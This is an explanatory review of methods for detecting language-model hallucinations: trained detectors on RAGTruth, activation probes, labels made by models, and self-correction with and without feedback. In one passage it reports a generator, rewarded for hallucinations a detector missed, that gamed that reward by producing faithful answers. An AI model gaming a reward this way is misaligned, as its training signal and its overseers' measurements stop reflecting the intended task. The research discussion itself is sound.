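The annotators sorted the errors into four types, according to whether a passage conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, and whether the error was evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, the model wrote that the best 3D ultrasound pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, where the source had 24 to 30 weeks. About 43% of the answers contained at least one error.

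These are faithfulness errors, because the annotators and the detector both read the source, and only some of them are also factual errors. The annotators marked anything the source didn't support, including claims that might be true, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards. (They gave such passages an extra tag, so that other researchers could leave them out.)

Niu and colleagues kept the answers to 450 tasks for testing and used the other 15,090 answers to fine-tune Llama 2 13B. The model received a source and an answer, and was trained to output the text of the marked passages.

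*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains a detector on the same marks. The detector is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text and labels each token but doesn't write anything. In one training example, the third quartile splits off the lowest 75% of the data according to the source, but the highest 75% according to the answer. The tokens of "highest 75%" get the label 1, and the other tokens in the answer get 0 unless they belong to another marked passage. The tokens of the source and the question get no label, so the detector's output on them doesn't affect its training. For a new answer, the detector gives each token a probability of being wrong and joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a flagged passage.

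The quartile answer also wrongly calls the median "the middle value of the lower half", but this error is unmarked in the published example. If it is also unmarked in the training data, those tokens are labeled 0, and training pushes the detector to accept them.

### The first results

Niu and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Llama with GPT-4 Turbo, which received only a prompt. For every 100 answers that contained an error, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98 but also flagged about 111 error-free answers, for an F1 score of 63.4. The fine-tuned model caught 81 and flagged 24 error-free answers, for an F1 score of 78.7.

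On the business descriptions in RAGTruth, GPT-4 caught every error with a precision of 64.3%. About 69% of these descriptions in the whole collection contain an error, so it could have done roughly as well by flagging all of them. GPT-4 had the opposite problem on ReaLMistake, where it missed most of the errors but was usually right when it flagged one. The tasks and prompts were different, so these results don't show that GPT-4 is a lenient or a strict judge in general.

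Locating the errors was harder. Only 18.4% of the characters GPT-4 Turbo marked were also marked by the annotators, compared with 55.6% for the fine-tuned model. Both models caught evident errors more often than subtle ones. The fine-tuned model did much better on business descriptions (F1 88.1 for whole answers) than on news summaries (59.1), where it missed almost half of the answers with errors.

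The detector was still useful. When Niu and colleagues chose at random between an answer from Llama 2 7B and one from Mistral 7B, 52.4% of the chosen answers contained an error. This fell to 19.3% when they accepted only answers in which the detector flagged nothing, but only 328 of the 450 tasks had such an answer.

### Whether prompted models have caught up

LettuceDetect did slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama despite having about a thirtieth as many parameters, and it could check 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) got the strongest recent result for locating errors by training Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model. They fine-tuned it on 5,090 of RAGTruth's training answers and used the other 10,000 for reinforcement learning, rewarding it for how much its marks overlapped with the annotators'. When the overlap was poor, a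 larger model sometimes criticised the small model's reasoning and asked a guiding question before the small model tried again, but the small model worked alone in the test.

The table gives scores on RAGTruth's test answers.

| Detector | F1, whole answers | Precision, passages | Recall, passages | F1, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 63.4 | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 78.7 | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.7 |
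| LettuceDetect, large version | 79.2 | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5, prompted | – | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| o3, prompted | – | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | – | 41.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.7 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, SOPO | 84.8 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |

The extra training helped SOPO locate errors but made almost no difference to how well it judged whole answers. Across ten repeated tests, SOPO still led a more standard form of reinforcement learning by 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.6). But Dong and colleagues trained each detector only once, so the interval doesn't account for variation between training runs.

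Prompted models still score below trained detectors on this measure. GPT-5 scored 20 points below SOPO and slightly below the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 4B, before training. GPT-5 is probably not worse than Qwen3 4B at comparing two texts. It found more of the marked text than any other detector in the table, but lost points because it also marked a lot of other text.

Some of what the detector marked may have been real errors that people missed. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's original labels miss a substantial number of errors, and uses a fuller set of labels for 408 of the test answers. Atasoy and colleagues found similar gaps in the labels for older news summaries.

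A prompted model also has to guess the annotators' habits. In the summarisation prompt they print, Dong and colleagues ask for hallucinated passages without defining a hallucination or giving an example. Fine-tuning teaches a detector how strict the annotators were and where they tended to start and end a mark. This helps it match new marks by the same people, but doesn't necessarily make it better at finding errors. I'd want to see GPT-5 scored against the fuller marks before concluding much from the 20 points.

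The gap is smaller when detectors judge whole answers instead of marking the exact words that are wrong. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B had an average F1 of 78.9 across RAGTruth's three tasks, compared with 74.5 for GPT-4o when it reasoned first and 66.2 when it didn't.

On LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 tests of faithfulness, the gap between prompted models and specialised detectors has nearly closed. GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1 with only a prompt, and the best specialised detector, FaithLens, averaged 86.4. (These scores average the F1 for errors with the F1 for clean claims, so they aren't comparable with the table.) On one of the 11 tests, a relabelled part of RAGTruth, a Qwen3 4B detector that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on reasoning about RAGTruth answers scored 93.5, and GPT-5.2 scored 89.2. On the other ten, the detector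 averaged about 81 and GPT-5.2 about 86. Training on people's marks still gives a small model an advantage on similar material, but apparently not on other material.

### What training adds to a smaller model

*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested trained detectors on questions about more than 700 people, places, events and things, in English and Chinese. The researchers labelled about 12,000 sentences from some 4,300 answers. The detector had to find the relevant part of a reference document and decide whether it supported the sentence, contradicted it or did not contain enough information to verify it. A fourth category covered sentences that stated no fact.

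| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 87.0% |
| InternLM2 20B, trained | 81.0% |
| InternLM2 7B, trained | 79.9% |
| InternLM2 20B, prompted | 63.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 47.9% |
| InternLM2 7B, prompted | 12.3% |

Training raised the 20-billion-parameter model's score by 18 points and the smaller model's by 68. Much of the smaller model's gain probably came from learning to follow the instructions, since its score before training, 12%, was worse than guessing among the four categories. If contradicted and unverifiable sentences both count as errors, the published counts for the trained 20B model give a recall of 78% and a precision of 85%. That model accepted 49 of the 181 contradicted sentences as correct.

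GPT-4's lead is hard to interpret because GPT-4 drafted the labels it was scored against. Ji and colleagues had people check and correct these drafts, and GPT-4's accuracy of 86.97% is exactly the rate at which its drafts agreed with the corrected labels. Annotators who start from a draft may accept a doubtful label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and every such case raises GPT-4's score.

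Ji and colleagues also tested their trained 20B model without the reference documents. Its accuracy fell from 80.2% to 59.5% on new topics, and from 81.8% to 61.2% on new questions about familiar topics. About 57% of the test sentences contained no error, so always answering "no hallucination" would have done almost as well. The documents came from encyclopedias commonly used to train language models, so the model had probably seen many of the facts before. A detector trained without documents might do better, since this one was trained with them. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat scores from RAGTruth or ANAH as evidence of how well models judge facts without documents.

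### Labels made by models

Labelling an ANAH answer by hand typically took one person 20 minutes. At that rate, the whole collection would have taken more than 1,400 hours, so Ji and colleagues started from GPT-4's drafts. Other researchers label errors without people. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (*CORTEX*, 2026) describe RAGTruth as the only public collection of its kind they know of in which people marked errors finely enough to judge individual tokens.

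GPT-4o labeled Furumai and colleagues' second test set, HalluRAG, by judging whole sentences. To train a detector on single tokens, they marked every token in a flagged sentence as an error. That rule would mark 12 words in the quartile sentence as wrong instead of two.

Checks of other model annotators suggest how often such labels are wrong. In ANAH, GPT-4's draft labels matched the final labels for 90% of supported sentences, 84% of contradictory ones and 76% of unverifiable ones. *TPA* (2025) compared its annotator, Claude Opus 4.6, with RAGTruth's human labels on 450 answers from Llama 2 7B and found an accuracy of 82% and a kappa of 0.64. The human annotators had marked errors in 51.8% of the answers. The published scores imply that Claude missed roughly 15% of those answers and flagged about a fifth of the others. Some of the answers that only Claude flagged may contain errors that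 the human annotators overlooked.

When an annotator misses an error, a detector trained on that label learns from the mistake. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) gives an example in which an answer adds "which killed 224 people", a figure that isn't in the source. The model judge missed it, so the answer was labelled as having no errors. Training on this example penalises a detector for flagging the figure and shifts its weights towards accepting it.

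As with the hotel annotators, the danger is that the detector could learn a pattern in the labelling mistakes, such as regularly accepting believable figures. If the same model labelled both the training and test answers, the test won't reveal the problem. A detector that copied every verdict of an annotator with 85% recall would appear to have 100% recall, and one that caught the death toll would score lower on precision.

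A trained detector can outperform the model it learned from, though. FaithLens learned partly from explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4 on LLM-AggreFact, and FaithLens scored two points higher after further training.

In Kovács and Recski's comparison, LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth's human labels, had an F1 of 70.2 on RAGTruth's question-answering task. Luna, an earlier encoder trained on answers annotated by GPT-4, had an F1 of 51.3. The difference could be due to the human labels, but Luna was also trained on different questions and used an older base model.

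Another approach is to have a model write the errors, so that nobody has to find them. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) trained a LettuceDetect-type detector on false answers and token labels written by a language model. However, the model may write something true. Yang and colleagues rewarded a generator for writing hallucinations that their detector often missed. Without safeguards, the generator learned to give faithful answers, which the detector correctly accepted but which were labelled as errors in the training data. None of the ten answers they checked by hand was a hallucination. With safeguards that tested whether the correct answer was missing or whether the text named something absent from the source, nine of ten were real hallucinations.

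In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) label their training data with an automatic score that compares names, numbers and other noun phrases in an answer with the retrieved text. Such a score might well accept "highest 75%", because the source contains the figure 75%.

### How many labels, and how far they carry

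There seems to be no published learning curve for RAGTruth showing how many labels a detector needs. Producing one would require training the same model on, say, 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 marked answers and comparing the results. The number of labels isn't the only factor in performance, since F1 on whole answers in the table rose from 78.7 to 84.8 between 2024 and 2026 while the pool of 15,090 training answers stayed the same.

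A few labels can still be useful for a narrower task than training a detector. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, used a small labelled set only to choose up to ten attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each token draws on earlier text. The detection score itself needs no training. On RAGTruth answers from Mistral 7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.76 for questions and 0.60 for summaries. For Llama 2 7B the figures were 0.65 and 0.56, so relying on so few labels makes detection less reliable.

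The range of topics the labels cover may matter as much as the number of labels. Ji and colleagues tested their detectors on new questions about familiar topics and on entirely new topics. The trained 20B model scored 81.8% on the familiar topics and 80.2% on the new ones. They recommend that future collections cover more topics before adding more questions per topic. With fewer than 800 sentences in each half of the test, the 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. A simpler version of the detector, which chose a category without writing anything, showed a larger difference (76.0% and 72.1%).

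Changing the collection has a bigger effect. SOPO's detector reached a balanced accuracy of 75.9% on LLM-AggreFact and an accuracy of 69.8% on HaluEval, a set of mostly artificial errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a detector fine-tuned on HaluEval does much better on it. All five of its detectors, including a fine-tuned one, had an F1 below 0.7 on collections of naturally occurring errors. On the paper's new collection, F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the source was longer than 5,000 characters.

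Adding more kinds of error to the training data doesn't necessarily help. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activations and found that one trained only on RAGTruth did better on RAGTruth than one trained on five kinds of error. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) trained new detectors for other languages because LettuceDetect's base model was trained mainly on English text.

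RAGTruth's own test can't show how a detector handles the mistakes of newer models, because the same six models wrote the training and test answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two with the fewest errors, wrote only 807 of the 7,664 answers that contained an error, so a detector trained on this collection learns mostly from the mistakes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. *TPA* tested its detector on new answers from Qwen3 8B, but Claude rather than people labeled the errors, so a detector that misses the same errors as Claude would score too high.

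## Teaching a model to predict its own errors from graded answers

RAGTruth's annotators had to compare every answer with a source text. When a model answers trivia questions from memory, labeling takes much less work, because a program can check each answer against an answer key. A researcher can ask the model thousands of questions, grade each answer right or wrong, and train a detector to predict the grade. The detector can be the model itself, after further training, or a probe on its activations. It can then judge answers to questions that have no answer key.

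The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that an answer is correct:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at one token in one layer of the model (4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B), w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To get w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the products.

Suppose the model answers a question with "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", and that h has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5). If the weights are (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and b is −0.3, then w·h + b is 0.6 and p is 0.65. The answer matches the answer key, so the grade is 1. With a step size of 0.1, training then adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.65) × h to the weights and 0.1 × (1 − 0.65) to b, which raises p for the same answer to 0.69. If the grade had been 0, training would have lowered p.

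These right-or-wrong grades carry far too little information to teach a model the facts it lacks. Each grade carries at most one bit, so 1,000 grades carry no more information than 125 characters of plain text. But they could teach the model to report a sign of error that was already in its activations. They could also teach it which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, or some quirk of the test set. Any of these would raise its score on questions like those it trained on, so testing it on questions of a different kind is more informative.

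### Asking and training in one paper

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried both asking models whether their answers were correct and training them to predict whether they would answer correctly. They used Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. These models are now outdated, but later work used both methods.

The first method, P(True), scores a model's answer by the probability the same model gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is true. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question helped it judge short answers.

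The researchers also put worked examples with the right verdicts in the prompt. These mainly improved calibration, meaning that answers rated 70% likely to be true were right closer to 70% of the time. They helped the model less with ranking right answers above wrong ones. With one fixed prompt, the largest model gave nearly all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above 50%, although the right and wrong answers got noticeably different scores. In a case like this, labels could correct the threshold without teaching the model any arithmetic.

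The second method, P(IK), short for "I know", predicts before the model answers a question whether its answer will be correct. For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". They then retrained the whole model, with an added output for the prediction.

The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the model usually gets right from the rest.

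| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but poorly to stories. The arithmetic questions ranged from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers, so a detector could do well on them by recognising hard calculations, which are easier to spot than hard stories.

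P(IK) depended on more than the question's subject. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%, although training had included only questions without added context.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, on different text and compared their P(IK) scores on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. A's scores averaged 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averaged 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore depended partly on what the particular model knew, but the differences were small.

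They also trained each model to predict the other's grades. B predicted A's grades as well as A did (both had an AUROC of 0.863), but A predicted B's slightly less well than B did (0.846 against 0.872). Most of what P(IK) learned was evidently useful for predicting either model's grades, as question difficulty would be.

### Reading the activations

Training for P(IK) changes the model's weights, so it can't show what the model already represented before training. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) instead trained a probe, which leaves the model unchanged, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained the probe, called SAPLMA, on 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and science. They made most of the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. SAPLMA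 is a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can learn more complicated rules than the logistic formula.

They always trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With activations from the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. OPT itself scored only 54% when prompted with a few labelled sentences on the test topic, less than the probe, which had labels only from other topics. Labels about companies contain no information about which country a city is in, so the probe must have been using something already in the activations.

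Wording alone can't explain the result either, because the same classifier scored 54% when it read embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model. But the prompting baseline was weak, since OPT could barely follow the instruction. With a newer model, the gap between prompting and the classifier would probably be smaller.

The sentences were also not OPT's own, so for a second test Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 statements, which three people checked on the web. The probe's accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, because it classified about 70% of the statements as true when only 49% were. Its AUROC was still 0.66 to 0.76. After the researchers reset the threshold using 30% of the statements, the best layer reached 71% accuracy on the rest. Labels again corrected a threshold, and here they had to come from the new kind of text.

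GPT-4, given only a prompt, correctly judged the truth of 84.4% of OPT's statements. A probe trained on the activations of OPT, a weaker model, did not match GPT-4, which knew more.

### Where in an answer the signal lies

SAPLMA reads the activations at the end of a sentence, which may be many words after the relevant fact. *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), compared probes at different tokens in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing the words after it wouldn't affect whether the answer is correct. The researchers used a language model to pick out the exact answer and trained a logistic regression on the activations at those words.

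The table shows the AUROC on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for the versions of the two models trained to follow instructions.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
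| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe at the end of the question has no access to the answer, so like P(IK) it can only predict whether the model will get the question right. It still outperforms asking the model about its finished answer. Moving the probe to the exact answer adds 9 points for Mistral and 6 for Llama, which roughly measures how much the answer contributes.

Comparing the first and last rows overstates the gain from labels, because token scores need no graded answers. The best probe beats token scores by only 4 points for Llama and by 10 points for Mistral.

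Orgad and colleagues also had Mistral answer each question 30 times and let the probe choose the answer it rated most likely to be right. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, sometimes by 30 to 40 points on questions that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. The probe can't choose well just by judging how hard a question is, because all 30 answers are to the same question. The largest gains partly reflect how those questions were selected, since their most common answer is wrong by definition and almost any other way of choosing would do better. Still, these gains and the improvement on every task suggest that the activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones in some cases where the model's choice of words does not.

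Probes were much less accurate when the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Another set of probes predicted how a model's 30 answers to a question would be distributed. They identified questions that got many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that got mostly the same wrong answer.

### How many graded answers are enough

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) graded about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 existing test sets and trained models on samples of them of different sizes. They used Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU, with and without its multiple-choice options. Another language model graded the open-ended answers.

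Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Scores kept improving with more answers, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. A trained Llama 2 7B separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any untrained model, including the newer Llama 3 models, did when asked for a true-or-false verdict.

Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the model without changing it, with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights inside the model. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but LoRA was clearly better on open-ended ones, especially when the model judged its answer in response to a written question.

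The absolute scores were modest. AUROC averaged 0.716 over six models trained with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions, and 0.702 without the penalty. The penalty made little difference to the ranking of answers, but it cut the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy from 29.9% to 10.8%.

Two further experiments help show what a detector learns from the grades. In the first, the researchers kept the questions and grades but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones. A detector trained on these data can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but not what a right answer looks like. It did about as well as the probe, but much worse than a LoRA model trained on the real answers.

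In the second, they replaced the model's activations with embeddings from separate programs, and classifiers trained on these did about as well as the probe. Mistral 7B also judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did. A detector for one model can therefore use another model's activations, which helps with commercial models whose activations are private.

This seems to contradict Azaria and Mitchell, whose classifier failed when it read BERT's embeddings, but the difference probably comes from the data. Their true and false sentences came from the same tables, so a sentence's topic didn't predict whether it was true. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a classifier can predict many of the grades by recognising hard subjects. A high score on real answers is therefore weaker evidence of a truth signal than the same score on matched sentences.

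### Labels without graders

A developer can also get labels without preparing an answer key. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MIND, a method that makes its labels from Wikipedia. MIND cuts an article off just before a name and has the model continue the text. If the continuation begins with the name in the article, MIND labels it correct. If the name doesn't appear at all, MIND labels it a hallucination. It then trains a small neural network to predict these labels from the model's activations at the last token.

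Su and colleagues call this unsupervised because nobody labels anything by hand, but the labels still come from outside the model, from the names in Wikipedia. They are also less accurate than an answer key. For example, if an article reads "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and the model continues "The capital of Connecticut is" with "a city on the Connecticut River", MIND would label the continuation a hallucination even though it is true.

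In an early test on 10,000 continuations by Llama 2 13B, half for training and half for testing, the classifier matched 71% of these automatic labels. To check MIND against human judgement, the researchers built HELM, a set of about 3,500 sentences from six models. Two people checked each sentence on Wikipedia and Google, and the researchers kept only the sentences on which both agreed. They report that MIND did better than earlier methods on this set.

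HELM doesn't test whether MIND works on other tasks, because its sentences are also continuations of Wikipedia articles. These articles differ from the ones used to train MIND but come from the same collection. Some of HELM's scores are also odd. SAPLMA's AUROC ranged from 0.30 to 0.70 across the six models, and most of the other methods scored below 0.5 on both Llama 2 chat models, which means they ranked answers backwards. Because so many different detectors did this, the test may be partly at fault.

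MIND has the advantage that a developer can rerun it for every new model. This is useful because a probe trained on one model's activations won't work on another's, where the same position in the list of activations means something different.

### Outside the training data

If labels teach a model to report a general sign of error, a detector trained on one set of questions should work on others. To test this, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten sets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense puzzles, and tried it on the other nine. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5. Similar results had led earlier researchers to suggest that models have a universal representation of truth. But the probes rarely beat token scores, which need no training.

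Even these results slightly overstate how well the probes work, because the researchers reversed the scores of probes that ranked answers backwards, counting an AUROC of 0.3, for example, as 0.7. This is reasonable when looking for any shared signal, but someone using the probe on a new task would need labels from that task to know to reverse it.

Transfer worked better between question sets that needed similar skills, such as trivia, film roles and questions that combine several facts. Tan and colleagues' probes did only slightly worse on a new set of factual questions. Kapoor and colleagues found that their LoRA models did about as well on social science as on other subjects, although the training data included almost no social science. These models also transferred between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, while a probe trained on multiple choice did poorly on open-ended ones.

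The most discouraging result concerns faithfulness errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) re-examined several detectors that read a model's internal states and had scored well on RAGTruth. One of them, ReDeEP, compares how much a model uses the supplied text with how much its stored knowledge changes the output.

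RAGTruth mixes three tasks with very different error rates. For Llama 2 7B, annotators found errors in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. So Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every business description and passes everything else. It uses only the task type, yet its AUROC was 0.712, compared with a published 0.704 for SAPLMA.

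The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data, so a detector could learn to respond to the format. A logistic regression on the last token's activations identified these prompts perfectly. The table shows how the detectors performed when they couldn't rely on the mix of tasks. The last column is for detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD.

| Detector | All of RAGTruth | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | SQuAD |
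|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every business description | 0.712 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA, retrained | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.552 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.514 |

(The three scores of 0.5 follow from the rule, which treats all answers to one task alike.)

Within a single task, logistic regression still did better than chance, so the activations held some information about errors. It also beat the more elaborate ReDeEP on every task. But on SQuAD all the detectors performed close to chance.

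The test may be somewhat harsh, because the researchers used the layers and settings that scored best on all of RAGTruth combined, and those may be the ones that best distinguish the tasks. A probe from a layer chosen to find errors within each task might transfer better. The results also concern answers based on a supplied text, so they don't contradict the better transfer between sets of trivia questions. They show that a detector's score on a mixed test set can come almost entirely from differences between the tasks in it.

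A small change in wording can make a probe fail. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that the SAPLMA probe fails on sentences containing "not". All its training sentences were affirmative, so a rule such as "accept sentences that resemble familiar true ones" would have fitted them as well as a rule about truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same kind of classifier on altered versions of true and false statements, and also attributes the classifier's success to superficial resemblance.

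Researchers were still using these probes in 2026, but that doesn't mean they have solved the transfer problem. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) trained logistic regressions on 12 models, including the reasoning model Qwen3 32B, and found consistent trends across three choices of token. *LUMOS* (2026) adapted SAPLMA to multiple-choice questions by scoring each of the four options and choosing the highest. All four options belong to the same question, so a classifier gains nothing from one of the shortcuts, recognising that the question is hard.

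## What a model does when told it is wrong

A grade can also go straight back to the model that gave the answer. If a model says that Paul Mounsey was born in Ireland, someone who knows this is wrong can say so, and the model can try again without any training. The reply helps more when fewer other answers remain possible. It reveals the answer to a true-or-false question, but for a birthplace it rules out only one country, which is far less than the proof about labelled errors requires.

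### Revising with and without labels

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much labels help when a model revises its own answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the researchers checked each answer against the true one and stopped once the model's answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers after up to two rounds.

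| Model and test | First answer | Revised with labels | Revised without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26 | 29 | 25 |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49 | 59 | 43 |

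Accuracy rose in every row with labels and fell in every row without them. HotpotQA comes closest to a test of factual knowledge, because the models had to answer its questions from memory. On that test, GPT-4 gained 10 points with labels and lost 6 without them. If it fixed ten wrong answers in both conditions, it must also have changed 16 of its 49 right answers to wrong ones when it had no labels. These counts are rough, since the test had only 100 questions. The scoring also required an exact match with the reference answer, so a model could gain or lose a point just by rewording a right answer.

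Some of the gain with labels requires no skill. On the common-sense questions, which have five options, a model that guesses among the options it hasn't tried will be right a quarter of the time on the first retry and, if that fails, a third of the time on the second. Two rounds of guessing therefore fix half of its wrong answers. This would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing but reached only 85.5%, apparently because it tended to stay with its first answer.

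The losses without labels depend partly on the prompt. The prompt for GPT-3.5 was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems even when the answer is right. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings on a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. Its accuracy still fell, but by no more than 3 points after two rounds, and sometimes by only half a point, which is one question out of 200.

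### What a stopping rule hides

Several well-known early reports of successful self-correction used labels in this way. In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues cite RCI, a 2023 method that revised an answer only if it was wrong. They object that this ignores the correct answers that revision would have made wrong.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Also suppose that, of the answers it revises, it corrects half of the wrong ones and changes half of the right ones to wrong ones.

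| | Revise all ten | Revise only the four labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 2 | 2 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Right at the end | 5 | 8 |

When the same model revises its answers in the same way, the number it gets right rises from six to eight with labels but falls from six to five without them. Someone who saw only the result with labels would think the model was good at correcting itself.

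In general, let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Revising everything changes accuracy by

(1 − a)f − as

Labels remove the second term, so the change can't be negative, even for a model that answers at random. If a detector has recall r and false alarm rate q, and the model revises only the flagged answers, the change is (1 − a)rf − aqs. In the example, a detector that caught half of the wrong answers and flagged a tenth of the right ones would raise accuracy from 60% to 67%. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same detector would lower its accuracy to 88%, because there would be fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

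Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model reliably improved its answers on general tasks using only its own prompted feedback. They excluded studies that used known correct answers or began with needlessly poor ones. They conclude that models can usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback, and that the main difficulty is producing that feedback. They allow for exceptions, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. The survey mainly covers work up to May 2024, before reasoning models became common.

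### Giving the location of a mistake

A label can also mark where an answer goes wrong. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding and correcting errors separately, using 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. For four of the five tasks, at least three people looked for the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

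To test correction, the researchers used the known location of the mistake. A program cut off PaLM 2's solution just before the mistaken step and had the model rewrite that step, with some randomness, up to eight times, until it differed from the original. The model then finished the solution. It was not told that it had made a mistake. For comparison, the researchers repeated this from a randomly chosen step.

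| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
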